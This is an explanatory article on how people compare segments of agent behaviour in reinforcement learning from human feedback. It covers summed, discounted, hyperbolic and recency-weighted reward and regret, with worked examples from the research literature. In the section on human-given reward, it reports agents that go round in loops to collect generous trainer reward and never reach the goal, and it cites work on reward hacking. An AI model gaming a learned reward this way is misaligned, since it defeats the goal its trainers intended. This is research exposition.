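# How people compare segments of behaviour: summed reward, discounted reward, regret and other models, and what they mean for reward learning

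## How a reward function is learned from comparisons of behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an artificial agent, such as a simulated robot or a language model, on people's judgements of its behaviour. In the most common version, a person picks the better of two samples of behaviour. When the behaviour unfolds over time, the samples are usually short stretches called segments. A computer uses many of these choices to fit a reward function, which gives a number to each step of behaviour. The agent then learns to maximise the sum of these numbers.

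The person never reports rewards directly, so the designer of the method has to assume something about how people choose before a choice can be evidence about the rewards. The usual assumption is that each step has its own reward, and that the person adds up the rewards in each segment and tends to pick the segment with the larger sum. Researchers have proposed several alternatives, in which people discount later rewards, judge how good the agent's decisions were, consider where the behaviour is leading, or base their choice on a few striking moments. The same choices can point to different reward functions depending on which of these the designer assumes.

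### States, actions, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and arrives in a next state s′, and these three together make up one transition. A transition function T gives the probability of each possible next state. The task is deterministic if each action in a given state can lead to only one next state. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) illustrate these terms with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The state is the picture on the screen, the actions are the moves open to the player's avatar, and the reward comes from the game's score.

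The reward r(s, a, s′) assigns one number to each transition. It is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current step. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point onward. Many tasks also have a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts for 8.1. With γ = 1, there is no discounting.

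The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s onward under a given policy, and V∗(s) is that value under the best possible policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) defines the optimal advantage of an action as A∗(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s), where Q∗(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal advantage compares an action with the best one available, so it is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other.

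Two steps with the same reward can have different optimal advantages. Suppose an agent is in a long corridor, five steps from a goal. Every step has a reward of −1 and the task ends at the goal, so the optimal value of the agent's state is −5. A step towards the goal brings −1 and leads to a state worth −4. The total is −5, which equals the value of the current state, so the step's optimal advantage is 0. A step away from the goal also brings −1 but leads to a state worth −6. The total is −7, so the optimal advantage is −2, which accounts for the wasted step and the step needed to undo it.

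### From recorded choices to a reward function

People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write down a reward for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a simple approximation will often score well without doing what anyone wanted. Christiano and colleagues instead learned the reward from people's comparisons of behaviour, and later work still follows their basic procedure.

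The agent acts under its current policy, and the program cuts segments out of its behaviour. A segment σ is a sequence of states and actions, with no reward attached. A person watches two segments as video clips, which in these experiments lasted one to two seconds, and marks one as better, the two as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. The program drops the incomparable pairs and stores the rest as triples (σ₁, σ₂, μ). The label μ is (1, 0) if the person preferred the first segment, (0, 1) if the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The program then fits a reward function to the stored choices, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximize the fitted reward. The process repeats with new clips from the improved policy. Contractors answered a typical query in three to five seconds, so the experiments with real people needed between 30 minutes and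 5 hours of human time.

The fitting step needs a preference model, a formula for the probability that a person prefers one segment to the other, given a reward function. A preference model has two parts. One is the segment statistic, the single number by which the person is supposed to score a segment. The other is a rule that turns two scores into a probability, and here nearly everyone uses the logistic choice rule:

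P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(σ₂) − score(σ₁)))

The sign ≻ means "preferred to". If the first segment scores 5 and the second 6, the probability that the person picks the first is 1 / (1 + e), or about 0.27. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 105 and 106 give the same probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5, and a segment ahead by 4 is picked with probability 0.98. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

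Statisticians call the rule the Bradley-Terry model, and machine learning papers often call it Boltzmann-rational choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies it with the binary logit model, long a standard tool for studying consumer choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) sets out one justification for the rule, which supposes that the person perceives each score with some random error and picks whichever looks higher. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the logistic formula. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the predicted choices as making the errors ten times smaller, so the choices alone cannot separate the scale of the rewards from the size of the errors.

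Under the rule, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap grows, but real people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

It remains to find the reward function whose predicted probabilities best match the recorded choices. The standard measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all stored comparisons:

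loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁) ]

For the earlier segments with scores 5 and 6, the comparison adds −log 0.73, or about 0.31, to the loss if the person picked the second segment, which was the more probable choice under the model. It adds −log 0.27, or about 1.31, if the person picked the first. Minimising the total loss is the same as choosing the reward function under which the observed choices were most probable. In practice, the program does this through many small adjustments, each of which raises the score of the chosen segment relative to the other. The size of each adjustment is proportional to the probability of the opposite choice under the current fit, which in this example is 0.73 if the person picked the first segment and 0.27 if the person picked the second.

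Recent methods for learning from comparisons, such as *PrefMoE* (2026) and *PrefO2O* (2026), still score a segment by the plain sum of its rewards and fit the reward function by cross-entropy. This approach fits the reward function to predict comparisons but then uses it to train an agent, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that this mismatch can lead to poor policies.

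### Why the preference model matters

The loss does not specify how to score a segment. As Knox and colleagues point out, the learning problem is under-specified until someone chooses a preference model, and different preference models lead to different learned rewards from the same data.

Suppose people compare two segments in the corridor, one of two steps towards the goal and one of two steps away from it, and prefer the steps towards the goal 98 times out of 100. Under the true reward of −1 per step, both segments sum to −2, so a program that models preferences by summed reward would predict an even split. To fit the choices, it has to change the rewards until the two sums differ by about 4, for instance by giving 0 to each step towards the goal and −2 to each step away. Another program might model preferences by regret, which is the return the agent lost by not acting optimally. The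 steps away have a regret of 4 and the steps towards the goal a regret of 0, so the true reward already predicts 98%. The first program therefore learns a reward that makes steps towards the goal better in themselves, while the second can learn that every step has the same negative reward, so the agent should reach the goal quickly.

In a task this simple, both reward functions lead an agent to the goal, but in other tasks they may not. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider a person who compares excerpts from chess games and cares only about winning. This person will often choose the excerpt in which the opponent loses a queen, because the capture makes a win more likely. If the program models people as adding up the reward inside each excerpt, it has to assign reward to the capture itself, but if it models them as also counting what they expect to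 happen next, it can assign all the reward to winning.

The same problem arises when reward is inferred from the paths people take, which *Human irrationality* (2021) examines. In one example, a person in a grid heads for a reward at the bottom when there is another at the top. A program that assumes the person is a noisy but far-sighted planner infers that the bottom reward cannot be much smaller than the top one. But if the person looks no more than four steps ahead, they never saw the top reward, so their path is no evidence about it. In the paper's tests, using the wrong model of the person harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

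How much harm an inaccurate model of the person does in general is less clear. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, constructed small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identified conditions they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. An approximately right model is therefore not always good enough, but the second result gives a reason to keep improving the models.

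### Three questions about the score

Discussions of preference models often treat "the sum of Markovian rewards" as one assumption to accept or reject. It is really several, and they can fail separately. Most of the proposed scores fit a common form:

score(σ) = Σ wₜ gₜ

Here gₜ is a number for step t and wₜ is that step's weight. One can ask what gₜ measures, whether the weights are equal, and whether gₜ depends on earlier steps.

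The per-step number learned from comparisons may be a reward or an optimal advantage, depending on how people compare segments. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) writes both the summed-reward and regret models using a sum of some function g over a segment's steps. For summed reward, g is the reward. For regret, it is the optimal advantage, because regret is the negated sum of the optimal advantages. The same procedure can fit g in both cases, but the result should be used differently. An agent given a reward should plan ahead to collect as much of it as possible over time, whereas an agent given an optimal advantage need only take the highest-scoring action in its current state.

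A similar dispute arose earlier over feedback on single actions, where a trainer watches an agent and presses a button for good or bad. According to Zhang and colleagues, some methods treated the button press as a reward. The TAMER algorithm treated it as a forecast of how well things would go under the policy the trainer had in mind, and COACH treated it as the action's advantage over the agent's current policy. In experiments with simulated feedback, whether these algorithms converged depended critically on whether the feedback was the kind they assumed.

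A plain sum gives every step in a segment equal weight. A discounted sum, which *OPRIDE* (2026) uses in the same logistic rule, weights step t by γᵗ instead. The two models are otherwise the same, since both add up Markovian rewards. Christiano and colleagues noted that leaving out the discount amounts to treating the person as indifferent about when things happen within a clip. The weights also affect how the reward function is fitted. Equal weights spread each adjustment evenly over the chosen segment, including steps the viewer hardly noticed, while a discount adjusts the opening steps most.

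Scoring each step without its history can miss something that matters. If a robot should wash a cup before putting it on the shelf, the final movement looks the same whether or not it washed the cup, so a score based on that movement alone would be the same in both cases. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) adds that people watch a clip in order, so earlier events can affect how they rate later ones. In its model, the score for each step depends on everything up to that step, and the weight given to each score depends on the whole segment. If the weights are all 1 and the history makes no difference, the model reduces to the plain sum.

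Whether a reward is Markovian depends partly on what the designer counts as the state. If the state includes a record of whether the cup is clean, the reward becomes Markovian. Christiano and colleagues did this in part for Atari games by letting the reward depend on the last four observations instead of only the latest.

| Model | Number for each step | Weights | Depends on earlier steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
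| Plain sum (partial return) | Reward | Equal | No |
| Discounted sum | Reward | γᵗ | No |
| Regret | Optimal advantage | Equal | No |
| Preference Transformer | Learned reward | Learned from the whole segment | Yes |

Because the questions are separate, a model can differ from the plain sum on more than one of them. Regret, for example, can also be discounted. Bootstrapped return, the model that Marklund and Van Roy favour, fits the table less neatly because it is the partial return plus the value that the person assigns to the segment's last state. If both segments start in the same state, however, it is equivalent to a sum in which each step's number is its reward plus the resulting change in state value, so it differs from the plain sum mainly in what the per-step number measures. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) combines a discounted sum with an estimate of how well the agent will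 do after the segment ends, so it changes the weights as well.

All of these distinctions depend on behaviour that extends over several steps. When a person compares two complete answers to the same prompt and nothing follows, the task is a single step, so there are no weights to distribute and no earlier steps to remember. The optimal advantage of each answer is its reward minus the reward of the best possible answer. The subtracted amount is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the logistic rule. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) observe in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the differences between preference models largely disappear in most language model training because its decisions are single-step. They expect the differences to matter more as training moves to longer tasks.

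## Adding up reward, with equal weights or with a discount

The plain sum is prominent largely because Christiano and colleagues used it to teach agents far more complex behaviour than anyone had previously taught from human feedback. They say a reward function generates a person's preferences if the person always prefers the segment whose rewards add up to more. Real choices are noisier, so they used the sum as each segment's score in the logistic rule. Their assumption that 10% of answers are random changes the rule's prediction from P to 0.9P + 0.05, so the predicted chance that a person prefers a given segment never exceeds 95%, however far apart the sums are.

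### The record of the plain sum

The robotics clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and the Atari clips lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Human answers were 50% to 100% as efficient as answers from a program that compared the true sums. Agents trained on 1,400 of the program's answers did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it rewarded behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

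The seven Atari games were harder. Agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons learned a good deal in most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The method also trained a simulated robot called Hopper to do one backflip after another, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time. It is not clear how anyone would write a reward for this behaviour by hand.

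These results are good evidence that a reward fitted with the plain sum can train an agent, but weaker evidence that people add up rewards. The synthetic answers came from a program that was written to add them up. The human raters did not always follow the official reward, and sometimes this helped. In the driving game Enduro, they tended to credit any progress towards overtaking a car, while the game gives points only for overtaking. Agents trained on the raters' answers did better than agents trained on the game's own score.

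The instructions also pushed contractors towards the plain sum. Contractors had to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and judge only what they saw in it. For Atari, they had to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, even if one agent had more lives left. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a dot, they had to prefer a steady medium distance to being near for a while and then far. A sum can still express this preference if the penalty grows faster than the distance. If the penalty is the squared distance, distances of 0 and 2 give a total penalty of 4, while distances of 1 and 1 give a total of 2.

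Summed reward is appealing in large part because it is simple. A program can compute the sum from the clip alone, whereas regret and bootstrapped return also need state values, which change whenever the learned reward changes. The sum for a long clip is the total of the sums for its parts, so rewards learned from short clips apply directly to longer behaviour. Over a whole episode of an undiscounted task, the sum is the return that the agent is supposed to maximise.

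That last argument applies best when people compare complete episodes. Knox and colleagues show that, in a deterministic task, regret and the plain sum give identical predictions if both segments start in the same state and end in terminal states. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated preferences and labels whole trajectories by summed reward for a related reason. It acknowledges that regret better predicts human choices between short segments, and so treats the sum as a more principled label for full trajectories. The drawback is that a judgement on a whole trajectory gives less information about which of its steps were good.

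### The case for a discount

Christiano and colleagues mention the lack of discounting only in a footnote, where they add that explicit discounting, or inferring the person's own discount function, would also be reasonable. Knox and colleagues write out the discounted score:

score(σ) = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Because t starts at 0, the first step always has full weight, and when γ = 0 it is the only step with any weight.

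*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated off-road robot on 350 human comparisons, with γ = 0.9, and also asked people for the reasons behind their choices. Adding the learned reward to the task's own reward raised the success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. The paper did not compare this discount with equal weights, so the improvement does not show which is the better model of people. A factor of 0.9 also discounts later rewards heavily in a long clip, giving the reward 20 steps after the start a weight of only 0.12.

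The main argument for a constant discount comes from economics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that Tjalling Koopmans derived this form of discounting in 1960 from two conditions on a person's preferences. Impatience means preferring an earlier reward to an otherwise equal later one. Stationarity means that preferences depend on the delay between two rewards and not on the calendar date. Under stationarity, someone who prefers a small reward today to a larger one tomorrow must make the same choice when both are a year further off. Exponential weights satisfy stationarity because γᵗ⁺¹/γᵗ is γ for every t, so each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion.

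Reinforcement learning has other reasons to discount. In a task that never ends, the sum of rewards can be infinite, while a discounted sum of bounded rewards is finite. Discounting also ensures that the standard method of computing state values settles on a single answer. Neither reason applies to a clip of 25 steps, whose sum is finite anyway. Diaz (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, notes that researchers often introduce discounting for technical convenience and then judge the finished agent by its undiscounted return. Diaz also distinguishes preferring to reach the same result sooner from applying a particular numerical weight to time, which discussions of discounting tend to merge. A person can do the first without the second.

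The reward hypothesis underlies the use of sums. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) quotes it from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. It holds that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) is about this claim. It cites *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019), which is about what kind of discount a rational agent would have.

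Pitis starts from preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a starting state together with a policy for everything that follows. Four of the seven axioms are the usual ones of expected utility theory. The fifth is that the agent is indifferent between policies that lead to identical behaviour. The sixth is that its plans before an action agree with its preferences afterwards, and the seventh is that differences in the very distant future eventually stop mattering. From these, Pitis derives the formula

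U(s, a) = r(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′)]

where U is the utility of taking action a in state s and then following a given policy, and E[U(s′)] is the expected utility from the next state onward. This is the usual rule for state values except that Γ can differ between states and actions. It can even exceed 1 in some of them, as long as discounting prevails in the long run. The axioms therefore allow a fixed γ but do not require one.

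In one of Pitis's examples, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and the agent can jump down a level but not climb back. Suppose someone models this with one state for each path and a fixed γ of 0.9, and chooses the rewards to fit the utilities of the best available behaviour. The model then values staying on the high path at −30 instead of 50 and staying on the middle path at −20 instead of 0, which reverses their order. The same reversal occurs for every other fixed γ below 1.

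Pitis also proves that, for any γ below 1, some reward function gives the best policy its correct value. The wrong discount therefore need not harm an agent that always acts optimally. But most clips come from agents that are still learning, so people often rank one imperfect piece of behaviour against another, and a fixed γ can get those rankings wrong.

The axioms support a discounted score for clips only indirectly. Preferences in tasks that end satisfy all seven axioms with γ = 1, which means without discounting. The axioms also concern prospects, which a rater never sees. Pitis points out that when someone is shown a recorded trajectory, it is unclear whether they should judge what happened or what could have happened, and that there is no obvious way to ask someone to compare abstract prospects.

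### How people discount

People do not seem to discount at a constant rate. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reviews three decades of research on choices between earlier and later outcomes. It describes several regular patterns that conflict with the standard discounted model, along with "spectacular variation" in the discount rates that different studies imply. Pitis quotes its verdict that the model "has little empirical support", but adds that a theory of rational choice can still hold even though people depart from it.

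The best-known alternative is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after a delay t has the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k is positive. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, cite evidence for this pattern in humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons. The weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly, which can make a preference reverse as time passes.

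In their example, a stranger offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money today. Between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366 days, many would wait the extra day. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.2 per day predicts both choices. Today's $1 million counts in full, while tomorrow's $1.1 million is divided by 1.2 and counts as about $917,000. With the year's delay, the weights are 1/74 and 1/74.2, so the two offers are worth about $13,500 and $14,800 today, and the later one wins. No constant daily discount factor γ predicts both choices, because the person compares 1 with 1.1γ in each case. At γ = 0.9 the earlier offer wins both times, and at γ = 0.95 the later one does.

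Such a reversal may be rational. Fedus and colleagues build on work by Peter Sozou, who treated the discount as the chance of surviving to collect the reward. If the danger per step is constant and known, that chance falls exponentially, and γ is the probability of surviving one more step. Now suppose the person does not know the danger, and each possible level λ has the probability density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), so that high levels are less likely than low ones. Averaging the survival chance e^(−λt) over all levels gives exactly 1/(1 + kt). In the example of the stranger's offer, if the promise is still good after 365 days, the stranger is probably reliable, so one more day adds little risk.

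Hyperbolic discounting makes the agent's objective harder to define. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that exponential discounting is the only kind that keeps preferences consistent over time. With any other kind, a plan that looks best now may not look best later, so there is no single answer to which of two policies is better. Fedus and colleagues approximated a hyperbolic agent by learning values for many discount factors at once and combining them. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) says they overlooked the need for policies that change with time, and reports that its time-consistent method learned faster and outperformed theirs.

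Knox and colleagues think hyperbolic discounting is a strong candidate for interpreting comparisons of segments. They are sceptical of fixing γ below 1 in advance, except for people trained in exponential discounting, as in some areas of finance. In short segments, the shape of the curve may hardly matter. If both curves give the second step a weight of 0.9, the third gets 0.818 under hyperbolic discounting and 0.81 under exponential discounting. By the 25th step, the weights are 0.27 and 0.08, so a learner would have a better chance of telling the two curves apart.

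Hyperbolic and exponential discounting also respond differently when the same opening is added to both clips. Suppose one clip has the rewards (1, 0), the other has (0, 1.1), and k is 0.2 per step. The hyperbolic scores are 1 and 0.917, so the first clip scores higher. If ten steps without reward are added to the start of each, the scores become 0.333 and 0.344, and the second clip scores higher. Exponential discounting would shrink the gap without changing which clip scores higher. An experimenter could run this test on people, and the results would show more about how they judge clips than their choices about money do.

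Evidence about money concerns people who are waiting for something. A rater who compares clips has already seen everything in both of them, usually within two seconds, and gains nothing personally from the earlier rewards, so there is little reason to assume that the rater is impatient in the same way. The order of events may still affect the rater's judgement through memory, which could favour the end of the clip over the beginning.

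### When the end of the clip counts most

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, includes a simulated teacher that it calls "myopic". For a clip of H steps, numbered from 1 to H, this teacher's score is

score(σ) = Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

The last step has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, so the first step has the smallest weight. The name is confusing because this teacher gives less weight to earlier steps, while myopia usually means neglecting the future. *B-Pref* justifies the weighting by suggesting that a person may remember the end of a clip better. This is plausible, but *B-Pref* does not estimate γ from human choices. Later benchmarks reuse the teacher unchanged, including *RIME* (2024), which tests methods meant to withstand unreliable answers.

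Recency weighting and discounting look alike on paper, but they push choices in opposite directions. Consider a clip with the rewards (5, 0, 0) and another with (0, 0, 6):

| Score | First clip | Second clip | Probability of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5 | 6 | 0.27 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 5 | 4.86 | 0.53 |
| Recency-weighted sum, γ = 0.9 | 4.05 | 6 | 0.12 |

Discounting multiplies the late reward by 0.81 and makes the choice almost even, whereas recency weighting applies the same factor to the early reward and makes the second clip a clear favourite. Adding an ordinary discount because raters don't weight every step equally could therefore make the model worse.

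Suppose the raters do weight recent steps more, and the program is given the first clip's reward, which is 5. The raters choose that clip only 12% of the time. To fit that rate, a program that uses the plain sum has to estimate the late reward at 6.95 instead of its true value of 6, and a program that discounts with γ = 0.9 has to estimate it at 8.58. The recency-weighted score still adds up every step, whereas the peak-end rule counts only the most intense moment and the last one.

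### Why human-given reward needed a steep discount

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, ran experiments on discounting with agents that people train by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. The program learns to predict these key presses and uses the predictions as the agent's reward. The experiments tested how far ahead the agent should look when it maximises this reward.

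Knox and Stone noticed that earlier researchers had all used steeper discounts than usual without remarking on it. Most of the discount factors lay between 0.7 and 0.9, and TAMER used 0, so its agent considers only the next reward. How steeply a factor discounts reward over time also depends on the length of a step. One project used 0.99 with steps of 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away was 200 steps away and had a weight of about 0.13.

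Their explanation begins with the fact that people tend to give more reward than punishment when training agents. In an earlier study by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, 16 of 18 people gave more rewards than punishments during the first quarter of training, when agents usually perform worst. Knox and Stone found that 45 of the 46 trainers in their own earlier work gave more reward than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game of Tetris gave more reward than punishment.

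Generous rewards cause trouble when a task ends at a goal. Suppose a trainer gives an average reward of 0.5 per step while the agent walks in a circle. With γ = 1, circling forever earns an infinite total, while reaching the goal stops the rewards, so the agent does best by never reaching it. With γ = 0.99, circling is still worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, which may be more than any path to the goal. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. With γ = 0, the agent compares only the immediate rewards of its actions, so the later rewards from a loop don't count.

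Knox and Stone's first test used records of 19 people who had trained an agent to drive an underpowered car up a hill. They learned a fixed reward model from each person's key presses, then trained new agents on the models with different discount factors. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. With every model, the agents collected more predicted human reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0 but did worse at the task, so the poor performance was not a failure to learn. All five agents that Knox and Stone inspected at γ = 1 were going round in loops.

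This test has a weakness because the people had been training an agent that looked only at immediate reward and may have adapted to it. So in a second experiment, each person trained an agent that used the discount factor being tested. The task was a small grid in which the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Knox and Stone divided 42 people among discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1, with seven to ten per group, and counted how many trained their agent to reach the goal five times.

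Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. It was significantly higher at γ = 0 than at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) or γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03), but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant (p = 0.44). The experiment therefore supports steep discounting but does not show that the factor must be exactly zero. Some trainers adapted. One, whose agent had γ = 0.9, reported that the reward key had little effect and that only punishment worked. Even so, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with positive total reward.

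Knox and Stone limit the argument to tasks that end. If the agent carries on from a new starting point after each success, reaching the goal no longer cuts off its future reward. They also warn that different keys or instructions might change the results. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) took up the difference between tasks that end and tasks that continue. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2015) then used six experiments to examine how trainers' generosity, the discount and the ending of tasks affect one another.

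The steep discount made up for the meaning of the key presses, which often seem to have expressed approval of the latest action rather than a contribution to a long-term total. None of this shows that people discount rewards when they compare clips. But the danger of loops can carry over to comparisons. Adding the same number to every step's reward does not change the prediction for two clips of equal length, so a learned reward can happen to be positive at every step. Christiano and colleagues avoided the worst of this by removing endings that depended on the agent's behaviour, although their reason was that such endings gave away information about the task.

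### When the discount factors do not match

The person's judgement, the preference model and the agent's training can each have their own discount factor. Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward without a discount, but trained their agents with γ = 0.995 on the robotics tasks and 0.99 on Atari.

The difference between equal weights and discounting is small within a clip. If the Atari rewards had been fitted with γ = 0.99, the last of the 25 steps would still have had a weight of 0.79. Over longer stretches, the difference can change what the agent does, even if the learned reward is perfect. An agent with γ = 0.99 prefers a reward of 5 now to a reward of 6 that arrives 19 steps later (less than 1.3 seconds of play), while a person who does not discount would want it to wait.

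If the program assumes the wrong preference model, it learns a distorted reward. Suppose the person comparing the earlier clips discounts with γ = 0.9, while the program uses the plain sum. The person finds the two clips almost equal. Given an early reward of 5, the program therefore estimates the late one at 4.86, when its true value is 6. An agent that trains on this estimate with γ = 0.9 discounts it a second time, to 3.94 from two steps away, so the agent's values for the two clips are clearly different.

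Using the same discount factor for fitting and training can still produce the wrong behaviour if that factor is wrong for the person. Suppose the person does not discount at all, but the program assumes γ = 0.9 for both. To fit the person's 73% preference for the late reward, the program estimates that reward as 7.41 instead of 6. From two steps away, an agent with γ = 0.9 values it at 6, so the two errors cancel. From four steps away, the agent values it at only 4.86 and takes the immediate 5, though the person would still prefer to wait.

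These examples compare events at fixed positions. When a program cuts clips at random, the same event appears early in some and late in others, so the fit would be a compromise between those positions, and some of the error should average out. The error would remain for events that always occur near the end of a clip, such as reaching a goal.

Knox and colleagues suspect that it is best to use the person's own γ both to fit the reward and to train the agent. This is hard to do because nobody can observe a person's γ, and it may not be constant. Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms also work well only with a lower γ than the task requires, though Knox and colleagues expect this weakness to be temporary. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used γ = 0.999 to compute policies and their returns, because without discounting, a policy that never finishes the task could have a return of negative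 infinity. This slight discount had a negligible effect on good policies.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies methods that infer a reward from a person's actions instead of comparisons. It proves that nearly all the usual models of behaviour need the correct discount factor γ to guarantee that the learned reward has the same best policies as the true one. The paper supposed that a nearly correct γ would give nearly correct policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) found that, for a wide class of models, an arbitrarily small error in γ can lead to a learned reward that is almost unrelated to the true one, so there is no general guarantee of this kind for the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes the same result.

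The reason is a change to the reward called potential shaping, which assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a path, each state's number enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With the right discount these terms cancel, so the best policies stay the same, and one cannot tell from actions alone whether the reward contains such terms. If the agent trains with a slightly different factor γ′, the cancellation is incomplete, and each step adds an extra reward of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′). If γ′ is only 0.01 below γ and Φ(s′) is 1,000, the agent gets an extra 10 every time it enters that state.

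This result does not apply directly to summed reward in clips. Potential shaping changes the discounted sum of an H-step clip by γᴴ times Φ at the last state, minus Φ at the first. Clips usually start and end in different states, so comparisons can reveal shaping that can't be detected from actions. How much this protects against a wrong γ is an open question. Knox and colleagues wrote in 2022 that discounting in learning from human preferences lacked a rigorous treatment, and called their advice speculative. None appears to have followed for comparisons of segments.

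Estimating the discount may be more promising than guessing it. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives a method for inferring a person's discount function from their actions when the reward is already known. A simpler test is to have people compare two clips, with the same event at the start of one and at the end of the other. If the event is worth 5 and the clips have three steps, someone who adds with equal weights picks each clip half the time. Someone who discounts later steps with γ = 0.9 picks the clip with the early event 72% of the time, and someone who discounts earlier steps by the same factor picks it 28% of the time. The clips need at least two steps, because the discount factor doesn't change the sum for a single step.

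## Judging the quality of decisions

A sum of rewards, discounted or not, measures only what happens within the segment. Someone who watches a robot walk away from its goal may object to the direction it chose, even if each step gives the same reward as a step toward the goal. In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed that people tend to prefer the segment with less regret, which is the return lost by not acting optimally.

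### How regret adds up

The simplest case is a deterministic task. Before step t, the most the agent can still earn is V∗(sₜ). After the step, it has collected the reward rₜ and can still earn V∗(sₜ₊₁). The regret of the step is the difference:

regret of step t = V∗(sₜ) − [rₜ + V∗(sₜ₊₁)]

An optimal step has a regret of 0, and any other step has a positive regret. The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps. For a segment of two steps, this is

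[V∗(s₀) − r₀ − V∗(s₁)] + [V∗(s₁) − r₁ − V∗(s₂)] = V∗(s₀) − (r₀ + r₁ + V∗(s₂))

The value of the middle state, V∗(s₁), appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. In a longer segment the same happens to every state between the first and the last. For n steps, this leaves

regret(σ) = V∗(s₀) − (Σ rₜ + V∗(sₙ))

Regret is what the agent could have earned from the start, minus both what it did earn (the partial return, Σ rₜ) and what it can still earn. Since less regret is better, the logistic rule uses negative regret as the score.

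In the corridor with a reward of −1 per step, an agent five steps from the goal is in a state worth −5. Two steps towards the goal lead to a state worth −3, and two steps away lead to one worth −7. The regrets are

towards the goal: −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0

away from the goal: −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4

These regrets produce a 98% preference for the steps towards the goal, whereas the plain sum predicts an even split. The starting distance makes no difference, because two steps in the wrong direction always waste four steps, including the two needed to undo them. If only one of the two steps went the wrong way, the regret would be 2 and the preference would fall to 88%.

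The two models should often predict different preferences in tasks like this, where the reward stays the same until the end. Knox and colleagues give chess, go and football as further examples. A clip from the middle of a game usually contains no win or loss, so the summed reward is the same for good play and bad.
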